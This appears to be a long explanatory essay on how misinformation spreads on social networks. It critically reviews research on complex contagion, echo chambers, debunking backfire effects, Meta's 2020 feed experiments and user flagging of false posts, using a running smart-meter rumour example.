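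If everyone has four friends chosen at random, the first two sharers, who are friends with each other, have three other friends each. The chance that they have a friend in common is only about 1 percent, because there are 998 other people to choose from. Usually, six people each see the story only once, and it stops spreading.

| Exposures needed | Circle of neighbours | Random friendships |
|---|---|---|
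| One | Reaches everyone in 250 rounds | Reaches nearly everyone within about ten rounds |
| Two | Reaches everyone in 499 rounds | Usually stops at once |

Random friendships help a simple contagion spread because they reach new parts of the network. For a simple contagion, the overlapping friendships in the circle waste exposures on people who already know, but a complex contagion needs this overlap to spread.

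Centola tested this difference by building online communities for 1,528 people interested in health. He gave each participant a set of anonymous "health buddies" and arranged the connections either in overlapping clusters or at random. Everyone in a given comparison had the same number of buddies. Participants received an email when a buddy joined a health forum. About 54 percent of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and joining spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to join after a second email than after one.

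Centola assigned buddies at random, which rules out homophily but also leaves out the trust between real friends. The behavior still spread to more than a third of participants in his random networks, so many people needed only one signal, and the strict requirement of two exposures in the circle exaggerates what happened. Most of the academics who moved to Bluesky also needed only one contact, which suggests that the number of exposures people need depends on what is spreading.

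### False stories that start in a cluster

In *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, Törnberg (2018) simulated what this might mean for false news. His basic network has 100 users with an average of eight contacts each, and 20 of the users belong to a potential echo chamber. A user shares a story once the fraction of contacts who have shared it exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.27, a user with eight contacts shares the story after three of them have. The story starts with one user in the potential echo chamber and all of that user's contacts, and counts as viral if it reaches more than half of the network.

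At this threshold, the story went viral about 65 percent of the time when connections were random. When Törnberg replaced about 60 percent of the cluster's outside connections with connections inside it, the chance rose to more than 85 percent. When he replaced more than about 70 percent, the chance fell quickly because too few connections led out of the cluster. In successful runs, the story first spread through the whole cluster and then to everyone else. Outsiders who would have ignored a single sharer were convinced by the number of sharers in the cluster.

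This happened even when the cluster's members were no more willing than other users to believe the story. Törnberg then lowered their thresholds to make them resemble people whose views the story fits. This increased the cluster's effect, up to a point. Giving the same lower thresholds to randomly chosen users produced almost no gain, so in the model, agreement and close connection reinforce each other. He found broadly similar patterns in networks based on politicians' retweets.

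This result shows only how clusters could help false news, since Törnberg assumes rather than measures that people need several exposures. His model also treats true and false stories alike, so a close-knit group of electricians could give Ben's correction the same start. Every story in the simulations begins inside the cluster, where it has the best chance of finding support. A story that begins outside and needs several exposures would have more difficulty getting in, because members of the cluster have few contacts outside it.

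### Hashtags as labels and badges

Hashtags make repeated exposure easier to study because a researcher can see exactly when someone first uses one. A hashtag describes a post and helps others find it, but it can also show which group the poster belongs to. On Twitter, conservatives used #tcot, short for "top conservatives on Twitter", on posts about all kinds of subjects, so it identified the poster's politics more than the post's subject. A tag such as #SpyMeters would show both that the post is about meters and that Anna sides with people who distrust them.

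Daniel Romero, Brendan Meeder and Jon Kleinberg studied 500 widely used hashtags in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics* (2011). For each tag, they looked at users who had seen k of their contacts use it, and calculated the proportion who began using it themselves before seeing another contact do so. They call the highest proportion across all values of k the tag's stickiness. Its persistence is roughly the average proportion divided by the highest.

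Suppose the chance of adopting a political tag is 1 percent after one exposure and 2 percent after each of the next three. For a joke tag, the chances are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent. Both tags have a stickiness of 2 percent, but the political tag has a persistence of about 0.88 (the average chance of 1.75 percent divided by the peak of 2 percent), compared with 0.5 for the joke tag. Someone who ignores the joke tag at first is unlikely to use it later, while further exposures to the political tag continue to matter.

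Romero and his co-authors found this kind of difference in the real data. Tags on controversial political subjects were unusually persistent, while conversational ones such as #dontyouhate lost their effect quickly. Early users of political tags were also more closely connected to each other than early users of other tags. This fits the idea that people want others on their side before they take a public position. Anna could annoy her colleagues if she alone uses #SpyMeters, but the risk is much smaller if five of them have already used it.

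Similarity between users and their contacts could also produce part of this pattern. A person who has seen five contacts use #tcot is probably conservative and might have started using it without seeing it so often, so the figures may overstate the effect of exposure. There is also an opposite bias, because many people who have seen a tag five times without using it never will, which lowers the figures for later exposures. Which bias is larger cannot be determined from the data. Centola's experiment is better evidence that repeated exposure itself has an effect, although it concerned a health forum, not politics.

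A hashtag's double role makes it awkward for opponents to use. If Ben posts his correction under #SpyMeters, people who follow the tag may see it, but he also makes the tag look more popular. If he invents another tag, he will mostly reach people who already agree with him. Marking the story as false also has a double role when friends can see who did it, because they learn that Ben is not on their side.

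### The cost of not joining in

People can lose approval by not sharing what their group shares. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, followed 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. When one member of a group didn't share fake news that other members shared, the others interacted with that person less over time. The researchers also ran another Twitter study and five experiments, and found that the social penalty for not sharing was higher for fake news than for other content. This penalty helped explain sharing even after they accounted for partisanship and whether people believed the news.

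The Twitter data alone could have another explanation. If Anna stops sharing stories about the power company because she has lost interest in them, she and her friends have less to talk about, so they may reply to her less often without meaning to punish her. The experiments make it more likely that social penalties have an effect, but they don't show how much of the lost contact on Twitter was punishment and how much was people growing apart.

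It is also unclear whether social pressure changes what people believe. PsyPost's *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized* (2023) reports that Lawson and his colleagues left this question for future research. People may share stories they know to be false to keep their friends, or the pressure may lead them to believe the stories. A correction would do little for people who already know a story is false, though it might help if it also reached their friends and made those friends less likely to drop them for not sharing it.

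A platform could try to reduce this pressure by showing how many people did not share a post. Feeds normally display only the people who reacted, which makes a story look more widely accepted than it is. *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media* (Jones, Diethei and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this idea with 1,424 Twitter users. A browser extension replaced about half of each person's feed with other tweets, most of them false claims about COVID-19. When participants went to like, share or reply to one of the inserted tweets, some saw a message showing how many people in their network had seen it without reacting, such as 710 out of 740. Others saw Twitter's misinformation label, both messages, or neither.

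In the first experiment, people who saw both the message about other people and the label liked or shared about half as many false tweets as people who saw neither. Most of these reactions were likes. When shown alone, the message and the label each made participants react less to harmless tweets too, and only the combination improved discernment. The later experiments always combined the message with the label, and a count for the participant's own network worked while a count for all Twitter users did not. After repeated exposure to the network count, participants also thought that people they cared about approved less of sharing false tweets, though Jones and colleagues consider this finding preliminary.

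The researchers invented the counts and always told participants that 95 to 99 percent of their network had ignored the tweet. They warn that real counts could encourage sharing in an echo chamber where most people had reacted. Such cases are probably uncommon, since most users share very little of what they see, even when they agree with it. A real count for the meter story would therefore probably show that most of Anna's friends had ignored it. This might make her hesitate, but it could also mislead her, because many of them may have believed the story and scrolled on.

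## How like-minded clusters form: the Italian Facebook studies and later tests

On a real platform, confirmation bias and social reinforcement act at the same time. A user likes a page because it fits her views, and her friends' likes bring her more of the same. A group led by the Italian computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi tried to observe both in a single set of Facebook data. Their papers, published from 2014 on, are among the best-known evidence that confirmation bias produces echo chambers. The data show two clusters of users who rarely interacted with each other, but the group's conclusions about credulity, corrections and the influence of friends have less support.

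### Two crowds on Italian Facebook

The researchers collected the public posts of 73 Italian Facebook pages from 2010 to 2014, along with the likes and comments on each post. Of these pages, 34 were about science and 39 about conspiracy theories, such as the belief that aeroplane trails contain secret chemicals. About 1.2 million people had liked at least one of the 271,296 posts. The researchers sorted the pages by whether readers could check their claims, not by whether the claims were true.

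They gave each user a polarisation score. For someone with x likes on conspiracy posts and y likes on science posts, it is

$$\rho = \frac{x-y}{x+y}$$

The score runs from −1 (only science) to +1 (only conspiracy). If Anna had liked 39 conspiracy posts and one science post, she would score 0.95.

Bessi, Coletto and colleagues (2015), in *Science vs Conspiracy*, call a user polarised if more than 95 percent of the user's likes went to one kind of page. By this rule, they counted 790,899 conspiracy readers and 255,225 science readers, together 87 percent of everyone who had liked anything. Brugnoli and colleagues applied the 95 percent cut-off to the score ρ instead. This is stricter, because a score above 0.95 requires more than 97.5 percent of a person's likes to go to one kind of page, but they still counted 758,673 conspiracy readers and 243,977 science readers.

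Many of these people may have had little interest in either subject. The average user liked fewer than eight posts in five years, and anyone with a single like counts as completely polarised. Conspiracy posts received 73 percent of all likes. A person who liked posts at random in that proportion would look polarised 60 percent of the time after two likes, 20 percent after five, and about 0.2 percent after 20. The label is therefore informative about heavy users, but it is weak evidence of the interests of people with only a few likes.

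The score also ignores everything outside the 73 pages. Someone who liked 500 football reports and three conspiracy posts counts as polarised towards conspiracy. The researchers chose the pages with help from Facebook groups that debunk conspiracy theories, and their science list includes pages that exist to oppose such theories, such as "Complottismo? No grazie" ("Conspiracy thinking? No thanks"). The sample therefore consists of two sides that were already arguing, with no newspapers or other general pages. A broader sample would probably show a less extreme split.

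Comments are better evidence of separation than likes, because people also comment on things they dislike. Science readers left 9.7 percent of their comments on conspiracy pages, while conspiracy readers left only 0.9 percent of theirs on science pages. Part of this tenfold difference arose because conspiracy pages published 77 percent of the posts. Relative to the number of posts available, science readers were about three times as likely as conspiracy readers to comment on the other group's pages. Both groups did so far less than if they had commented at random.

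Brugnoli and colleagues found that users liked posts almost exclusively from one side, and they take this as evidence of challenge avoidance. But likes can't show whether users avoid opposing posts, because someone who reads both sides and likes only what they agree with gets the same score as someone who reads only one side.

### Reactions to satire

Two other pages in the Italian data posted 4,709 parodies of conspiracy theories. One parody claimed that aeroplane trails contain the active ingredient of Viagra. Another, on the supposed "anti-hypnotic" effects of lemons, got more than 45,000 shares. Such satire sometimes fools people. Bessi and colleagues report that activists based arguments in real debates on a joke about a Senator Cirenga, whose law would give politicians 134 billion euros if they lost their seats.

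About four in five of the polarised users who reacted to the parodies were conspiracy readers. (The abstract gives 78 percent for likes and 81 percent for comments, and the main text swaps the two figures.) In the group's 2014 paper, Bessi and colleagues treat conspiracy readers' liking of satire as a sign of high credulity. But conspiracy readers made up 76 percent of all polarised users, so they would have made up about the same share of those who reacted even if both groups had been equally likely to react. The percentages imply that a conspiracy reader was only about 1.1 to 1.4 times as likely to react as a science reader.

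Very few members of either group liked a parody (3,888 of about a million polarised users in all), and some who did may simply have found it funny. These figures are compatible with conspiracy readers being somewhat more credulous, but the difference is much smaller than "four in five" suggests.

### How posts travelled

In *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation* (2015, published in PNAS in 2016), Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues traced how posts from 67 science and conspiracy pages passed from one person to the next. They multiplied the polarisation scores of each pair of consecutive sharers. If Anna scores 0.9 and Carla 0.8, the link between them scores 0.72. If Ben scores −0.7, a link between him and Anna scores −0.63. Almost none of the links were negative, and the researchers concluded that similarity between users drives the spread of content.

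This result is weaker than it seems, because both people on a link have shared the same post. If 95 percent of the people who share conspiracy posts leaned towards conspiracy, two sharers picked at random would lean the same way about 90 percent of the time, even if friendship had no effect on sharing. To find out whether agreement between friends drives sharing, a researcher would also need to know which friends saw the post and did not share it.

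The cascades themselves were similar in some ways. For both kinds of content, about 40 percent lasted less than five hours from the first share to the last. But the largest conspiracy cascade had 2,422 sharers and the largest science cascade only 952, and conspiracy posts that stayed in circulation longer also tended to reach more people. (A parody beat both, with 3,945.)

The largest science cascades had an average link score between 0.5 and 0.8, while the largest conspiracy cascades averaged about 0.25. The most widely shared conspiracy posts therefore seem to have spread through people who were less committed, or more mixed, than the core audience. This pattern fits Törnberg's simulations, in which a story first gathers support inside a cluster and then reaches outsiders, better than it fits a sealed echo chamber.

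Del Vicario and colleagues also built a model of these cascades. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, each story has a position on the same scale, and a user shares the story if the two are no more than δ apart. About a fraction 2δ of users will then share any given story. If each sharer can pass it to z friends, the average number of new sharers per sharer is μ, and m first sharers produce an average cascade of size S:

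$$\mu \approx 2\delta z \qquad S \approx \frac{m}{1-\mu}$$

With eight friends and a δ of 0.05, μ is 0.8, so ten first sharers lead to a cascade of 50. If δ falls to 0.04, the cascade shrinks to about 28. If δ stays at 0.05 but half of each person's friends belong to the other camp and never pass the story on, the cascade shrinks to about 17. Small differences in how congenial a story is, or in how alike friends are, can therefore greatly change its reach.

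The model can reproduce the sizes of real cascades, but it assumes that people share only what is close to their own opinion. The good fit shows that confirmation bias could produce such cascades, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

### The influence of friends

Brugnoli and colleagues had data on who was friends with whom, so they could compare users with their friends. The first two columns below give their figures for the proportion of friends on the same side. The last column shows the proportion expected if friendships within the dataset were random, given how many users were on each side.

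| Users | Least active | Most active | Random friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy readers | 62% | 87% | 63% |
| Science readers | 30% | 66% | 20% |

If the friends counted are mostly people in the dataset, as seems likely, the least active conspiracy readers had about as many like-minded friends as expected by chance. The most active conspiracy readers had many more, as did science readers at every level of activity. Homophily is therefore clear among committed users, but these figures do not show whether they chose like-minded friends or became more alike after becoming friends.

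The researchers next looked at how people spread their likes over the pages on their own side. If a user gives a fraction $\phi_i$ of their likes to page i, the effective number of pages is

$$L = \frac{\left(\sum_i \phi_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^4}$$

Anna's L is 2 if she divides her likes equally between two pages, but only about 1.1 if she gives one of them 80 percent. Most users concentrated on very few pages even when their like-minded friends were active on many. Brugnoli and colleagues infer that reinforcement seeking limits the influence of friends, even inside an echo chamber. But they treated each user's friends as one group, which almost always covers more pages than any single member does. Ten friends who each like two pages, as Anna does, could cover 20 between them.

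More active users liked more pages. Zollo (2019), in *Dealing with digital misinformation*, sorts the conspiracy posts into environment, diet, health and geopolitics, and reports that each further like on one subject raised the probability of moving on to another by 12 percent. A user might start with electricity meters and end up reading about vaccines. Some of this movement is to be expected even without growing commitment, since people who use Facebook more will come across more subjects.

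Brugnoli and colleagues used Granger causality to test whether friends influence when people like things. The method checks whether friends' likes on earlier days improve a forecast based only on the user's own past likes. They ran the test for users with at least the average number of likes (13 for science and 12 for conspiracy). Friends' activity significantly improved the forecast for about 29 percent of these science readers and 34 percent of the conspiracy readers.

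Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so the pattern is real, but the test detected nothing for roughly two-thirds of users. It may have missed some influence, because a dozen likes over several years is little data. It may also count shared tastes as influence, since Carla and Anna could like the same popular post a day apart without either affecting the other.

The researchers also reported one minus each test's p-value as a "peer influence probability", which is a mistake. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if friends' activity has no predictive value. In that case, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average "peer influence probability" would be 50 percent even if nobody were influenced.

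This measure rose with users' activity, and Brugnoli and colleagues concluded that friends matter more to committed users. But p-values also shrink as data accumulate, so the measure would have risen even if friends had influenced everyone equally. Suppose friends have the same modest influence on two people, and the second has four times as much data as the first. If the first person's test statistic is one standard error from zero, p is 0.32 and the supposed probability of influence is 68 percent. The second person's statistic would be about two standard errors from zero, giving a p of 0.05 and a supposed probability of 95 percent.

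### Do corrections backfire?

The most worrying claim from these studies is that corrections make conspiracy readers more committed. Bessi and colleagues' 2014 paper looked at 4,502 posts from six Italian debunking pages. Science readers liked and commented on these posts, while conspiracy readers mostly ignored them. The researchers then tested whether conspiracy readers who had commented on a debunking post kept liking conspiracy posts for longer than those who hadn't.

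Among people with about ten likes, commenters and non-commenters barely differed. Among those with about 450, commenters stayed active for longer. The same pattern appeared among people who had commented on the parodies. A joke about Viagra and a careful correction seem unlikely to deepen someone's beliefs in the same way. A simpler explanation is that people who comment on all sorts of posts are keener Facebook users and stay active for longer.

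Zollo, Bessi and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking in a world of tribes*, repeated the work with 54 million American users and 50,220 debunking posts. Their list of 330 conspiracy pages included two about smart meters, as well as a soap company and the television doctor Mehmet Oz. Science readers gave 67 percent of the likes on debunking posts, and conspiracy readers gave 6.5 percent.

Of 9.8 million conspiracy readers, 117,736 (1.2 percent) interacted with a debunking post. Zollo and colleagues describe these people as commenters, but conspiracy readers left only about 19,000 comments on the debunking posts, so the figure probably includes people who only liked one. The researchers also could not tell how many of the rest ignored the corrections, because they had no record of who saw them. A correction may never reach a user's feed if none of their friends follow the page that posted it.

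Conspiracy readers who had not interacted with a debunking post were about twice as likely to stop liking conspiracy posts at any given time as those who had (a hazard ratio of 2.07). The ratio for commenting was 1.76. But people who stay longer have more opportunities to interact with a debunking post, so this comparison would favour the backfire theory even if corrections did nothing.

Suppose there are 2,000 conspiracy readers. Half lose interest after one month and the other half after 24 months. Corrections have no effect on any of them, and each reader has a 1 percent chance each month of commenting on a debunking post. About 10 of the short-stay readers and 214 of the long-stay readers will comment. The commenters will have stayed for 23 months on average and everyone else for 11, so the corrections will seem to have doubled how long people stayed.

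Zollo and colleagues also compared the same users before and after their first comment on a debunking post, and found that they liked and commented on conspiracy posts more often afterwards. Zollo later called this a backfire effect. Comparing users with themselves avoids the problem of differences between keen and casual users, but timing could still explain the result. People may start arguing with debunkers when their interest in a subject is growing, in which case their activity would have risen anyway. To check this, the researchers would have had to follow, over the same dates, similar users who did not comment on debunking posts.

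In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect in experiments, where the researcher decides who sees a correction. Conservatives who read a news story with a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. In the much larger experiments of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no issue on which a correction made people believe the falsehood more.

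These experiments are much better evidence about beliefs than the Facebook data, so Ben need not worry that his correction will make Anna more certain. But the Facebook studies measured activity, and a correction could weaken people's belief while annoying them into posting more. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found something like this in a 2021 Twitter field experiment, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. They used Twitter accounts to send polite replies with a fact-check link to 2,000 users who had shared false political news. Over the next day, those users retweeted less reliable and more partisan sources, and their retweets contained more toxic language. Ben's public reply could therefore worsen what Anna shares next, even if it makes her doubt the meter story a little.

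### Comparisons across platforms

Matteo Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues extended this work beyond Facebook in a paper first released as *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) and then published in PNAS in 2021. They estimated each user's leaning on subjects such as vaccines, abortion and gun control, and compared it with the average leaning of the people that user interacted with. On Facebook and Twitter, users formed separate clusters with opposite leanings. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning cluster, and users of Gab, a small network popular with the American far right, formed a single right-leaning one.

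By this measure, Gab contains no opposing echo chambers. A person who uses only Gab will still mostly encounter people who agree with them, because few people who disagree have joined. Users can be equally isolated whether two opposing clusters share one site or each has its own. The researchers also had to define interaction differently on each platform, for instance as following on Twitter and replying on Reddit. Following is a sign of interest or approval, but people often reply to disagree, so part of the difference between platforms may come from how interaction was measured.

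Cinelli and colleagues suggest that ranking algorithms could explain why Facebook was more segregated than Reddit. That is possible, but the sites also differ in how they group people, Reddit by subject and Facebook by friendship. Differences in who joins each site could also produce the same result, as in earlier comparisons of the two.

Most research on echo chambers does not deal directly with false news. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) found 23 studies that connected the two, and only seven of those focused mainly on misinformation. In one study it covered, 10 percent of the hub communities produced 36 percent of the retweets of false information.

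### Experiments that changed the feed

If a one-sided feed maintains people's beliefs, changing the feed should change those beliefs. Researchers tested this during the 2020 American election in a joint project with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the project's early papers, one of which is directly about echo chambers.

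In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) first measured what all active American adults on Facebook saw. About half of what a typical user saw came from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, though only a small part of this material was political. For three months, the researchers then reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 consenting users. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers detected no change on eight measures chosen in advance, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims.

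Participants reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before, as one would expect if their preferences stayed the same while the supply shrank. Like-minded sources still made up more than a third of what people saw, and many of the missing posts would have been about families and holidays. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a moderate change in a Facebook feed, but not about leaving an echo chamber.

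A more drastic experiment from the same project paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Their hostility towards the other party and their views on political issues hardly changed. Facebook users who stayed away knew less about the news in general. They also seemed to believe slightly fewer false stories, though this was not one of the main results.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, dealt with false content. It defined a source as untrustworthy if Meta's outside fact-checkers had caught it publishing misinformation at least twice. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), such sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1 percent on Instagram. On Facebook, 23 percent of users accounted for about 80 percent of the exposure, mostly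 to sources they had chosen to follow.

From late September to late December 2020, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of about half of the more than 15,000 volunteers. This reduced exposure in the feed by about 70 percent. The removal did not detectably change any of ten measures on either platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation and trust in the media. The result was the same for people who had seen the most of this content beforehand, although the estimates for them are less precise.

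Most participants saw little false content to begin with. On Facebook, average views of untrustworthy sources fell from 5.6 to 2.6 a day, a drop of 54 percent rather than 70, probably because people also found such content outside the main feed. If exposure was as unequal among the volunteers as among all users, views fell by less than one a day for the least exposed 77 percent and by about ten a day for the other 23 percent. The overall average therefore mostly describes people whose exposure barely changed, so the result for heavy users is more important, although it is less precise.

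Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, raises further doubts in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Around early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures against false content for all users, so the control group's feeds already contained less of it than usual, by one estimate 24 percent less. The study also counted a source as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught it twice. This could matter a great deal, because unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers had caught.

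Evidence from outside the project is consistent with the experiments. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity, one set from the 2020 election and another from the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was observational, but it covered four platforms and did not depend on Meta's detection of bad sources.

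These results make it unlikely that a few months of congenial or false posts on Facebook have a large effect on what the average American adult believes. They count against the Italian group's suggestion that exposure to unsupported claims makes people credulous, but not against the separation the group observed, since strong beliefs can lead people into a cluster that didn't create those beliefs. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author of the 2026 experiment, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who see such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out.

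The experiments also can't show how people first came to believe something. Anna would not start to trust the power company because three posts a day had disappeared from her feed. Someone who has no opinion about the meters and hears about them from five friends is in a different position, but the experiments were not designed to identify such people.

Another limitation is that the researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Anna's friends would still have seen the meter story, talked to her about it and approved when she shared it, so social reinforcement would have continued almost as before. If a platform removed the story for everyone, those reactions would disappear too. Removing it everywhere could stop the story if it spreads as a complex contagion, but removing it from one feed in a thousand would not.

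Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also affects the people who write posts. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post learn which kinds spread and write more of them. Over time this changes what is available to everyone, including users whose own feeds an experiment has altered. Comparing two groups of readers for three months cannot detect this effect, because both groups draw on the same supply of posts.

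Researchers can no longer repeat the 2026 experiment on Meta's American platforms because it relied on outside fact-checkers to identify untrustworthy sources, and Meta stopped using them in the United States in 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to false content could now increase considerably, and their results from 2020 give little indication of what much greater exposure would do.

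## Why the people most exposed to a false post seldom flag it

With outside fact-checkers gone from Meta's American platforms, it matters more whether users report false posts themselves. A user can flag the meter story only after seeing it, doubting it and deciding to act on the doubt. The number of flags from any group of viewers is therefore

$$\text{flags} = \text{viewers} \times P(\text{doubt}) \times P(\text{flag} \mid \text{doubt})$$

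Suppose 1,000 people see the story. Of these, 900 are sympathetic to it, like Anna, and 100 are opposed, like Ben. The percentages below are invented.

| Viewers | Number | Doubt the story | Doubters who flag it | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 900 | 10% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Opposed | 100 | 70% | 10% | 7.0 |

Sympathetic viewers make up nine-tenths of the audience but submit only about a fifth of the flags. An opposed viewer is seven times as likely as a sympathetic one to doubt the story and, if they doubt it, five times as likely to flag it, so they are 35 times as likely to flag it overall.

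The number of flags also depends on who sees the story. If 500 viewers were sympathetic and 500 opposed, the same story would get 36 flags instead of about nine. A platform that reviews the most-flagged posts first would then reach the story sooner, even though the story would be equally false in both cases.

### Who sees false posts

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records. They used a sample of tweets from the accounts each person followed to estimate what appeared in that person's feed. One percent of the accounts received 80 percent of the links to fake news sources, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack their procedures for getting facts right.

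Sixteen percent of people on the right got at least a twentieth of their political links from fake news sources, compared with 2.5 percent of people on the left. Exposure also rose with interest in politics. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds typically had twice the proportion of fake ones, and so 20 times as many fake links in total.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how concentrated reading was. The typical account in the top 1 percent had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, far more than anyone could read, and the researchers suspected that many of the heaviest accounts were partly automated. On Facebook in 2020, a much larger minority, 23 percent of users, accounted for a similar share of exposure to untrustworthy sources.

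More recent work also finds that exposure is uneven. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* finds that users with more extreme politics were exposed to more misinformation from politicians and other prominent figures, and that this pattern was stronger among conservatives. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports that well-connected accounts are no more likely than others to share misinformation, but what they do share reaches many more people. A single post by such an account can therefore spread a false story well beyond its usual audience.

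*Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) labels 8 percent of users in its pandemic Twitter data "creators" of fake news and the other 92 percent "consumers". A creator was anyone whose own tweets were at least 20 percent fake, and everyone else counted as a consumer. Because these labels depend on what people posted, the 92 percent figure is weak evidence that fake news reached a wide audience.

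People who see a false story don't necessarily believe it. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) combined Twitter data with surveys on 139 popular news articles, 37 of which fact-checkers rated false or misleading. For each article, they estimated how many users of each political leaning could have seen it, then multiplied each number by the proportion of survey respondents with that leaning who believed it. The false articles had about 16.5 million potential exposures, and in 5.8 million of these (35 percent) the user was likely to believe the article. The users likely to believe the false articles had more extreme politics than other exposed users.

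By this estimate, most people who see a popular false article would not call it true, so an audience that is nine-tenths sympathetic would be unusual. But that majority includes people who would say they couldn't tell, and people who are unsure have little reason to flag anything. The researchers also assumed that belief depends only on politics, whereas people who choose to follow someone who shares false articles are probably easier to convince than others with the same politics. Tokita and colleagues add that less popular articles may stay within partisan circles. The invented audience is therefore more realistic for a story shared among Anna's friends than for one that millions of people see.

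Believers also tend to see a false article slightly earlier. In the first hour, 43 percent of newly exposed users were receptive, compared with 38 percent a day later. The difference is small, but the early hours matter because the typical false article reached half its receptive audience within three hours. In the researchers' simulations, making a false article 75 percent less visible reduced receptive users' exposure by up to 68 percent if the platform acted immediately, but by 25 percent or less if it took more than ten hours. If a platform waits for sceptics to flag an article before checking it, most of the people likely to believe it may already have seen it.

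### Who checks a claim

Someone who is unsure about a story can look it up. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge whether 18 news items were true or false. About half of the participants could press a button up to nine times to learn whether an item was true. This group used about seven checks on average and judged 72 percent of the items correctly, compared with 54 percent for people without the button.

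Participants were about 22 percentage points less likely to check items they had already heard of. Bodishtianu and colleagues tested whether familiarity was the cause by inviting some participants back more than a year later and showing them nine old items and nine new ones. Having seen an item before lowered the chance of checking it by about 15 percentage points. The researchers think this is because people have limited attention and feel they already know enough about a familiar claim.

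At the end of the original experiment, however, the researchers had told everyone which items were true, so some people may have skipped a check because they remembered the answer. If familiarity does discourage checking, the effect would be worst in a close-knit group. Anna would be less likely to look up the meter story after five friends had posted it, and repetition also makes false headlines seem truer.

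The evidence that people avoid checking what they want to believe is weaker. Bodishtianu and colleagues expected participants to check less when an item suited their politics, but found no such effect. Democrats were 7 to 9 points more likely to check items that suited Republicans. Republicans showed no matching tendency, but they made up only 18 percent of participants, so the study could easily have missed one.

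People may even check congenial claims in order to confirm them. Walter, Edgerly and Saucier (2021), in *Trust, Then Verify*, cite earlier work in which people were more inclined to verify congenial headlines that they already thought were true. Checking can still expose a false claim if the person uses a reliable source, as everyone who pressed the button did. Anna might instead search for "meters recording conversations" and find more copies of the same story.

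Sympathetic readers therefore probably doubt a false story less often mainly because they more readily accept claims that fit their views, rather than because they refuse to check them.

### Reporting a headline known to be false

Researchers can study the decision to report a post separately from belief in it by telling people that the post is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) did this with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. They showed each participant one false headline that favoured the participant's own party and one that favoured the other, each with a note that outside fact-checkers had found it false. They then asked whether the participant would report the headline as harmful, whether the platform should remove it, and whether removal would be censorship.

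| Answered yes | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would report the headline as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Democrats were 13 points less likely to report a false headline if it favoured their own party, while Republicans were equally willing to report headlines favouring either side. Some of the Democrats' reluctance came from not believing the fact-checkers, since participants still rated about 20 percent of the headlines as accurate. The bias was smaller, but still present, among Democrats who accepted that the headlines were false.

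This bias is much smaller than the one in the invented example, where opposed doubters were five times as likely to flag the story as sympathetic ones. The Democrats' answers imply that they would report about 56 percent of uncongenial false headlines and 43 percent of congenial ones. If the same ratio applied in the example, about 7.7 percent of sympathetic doubters would flag the story instead of 2 percent. Sympathetic readers would then supply 6.9 flags, about half of the total, despite making up nine-tenths of the audience. The remaining shortfall would be mostly because so few of them doubt the story.

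In Appel and colleagues' survey, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to report false headlines of any kind, and this gap was larger than the effect of which party a headline favoured. People on the right also saw more fake news on Twitter in 2016. If both patterns hold on a platform today, the people who see the most false news would report less of it even when they recognise it, because many of them object to removing posts at all. A platform that used flags only to add context might get more reports from them, but the survey didn't test that.

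The survey may also mix up falsehood and harm. Someone might agree that a headline about President Biden breaking his own mask mandate is false and still see no harm in it. And saying that one would report a post is easier than reporting it.

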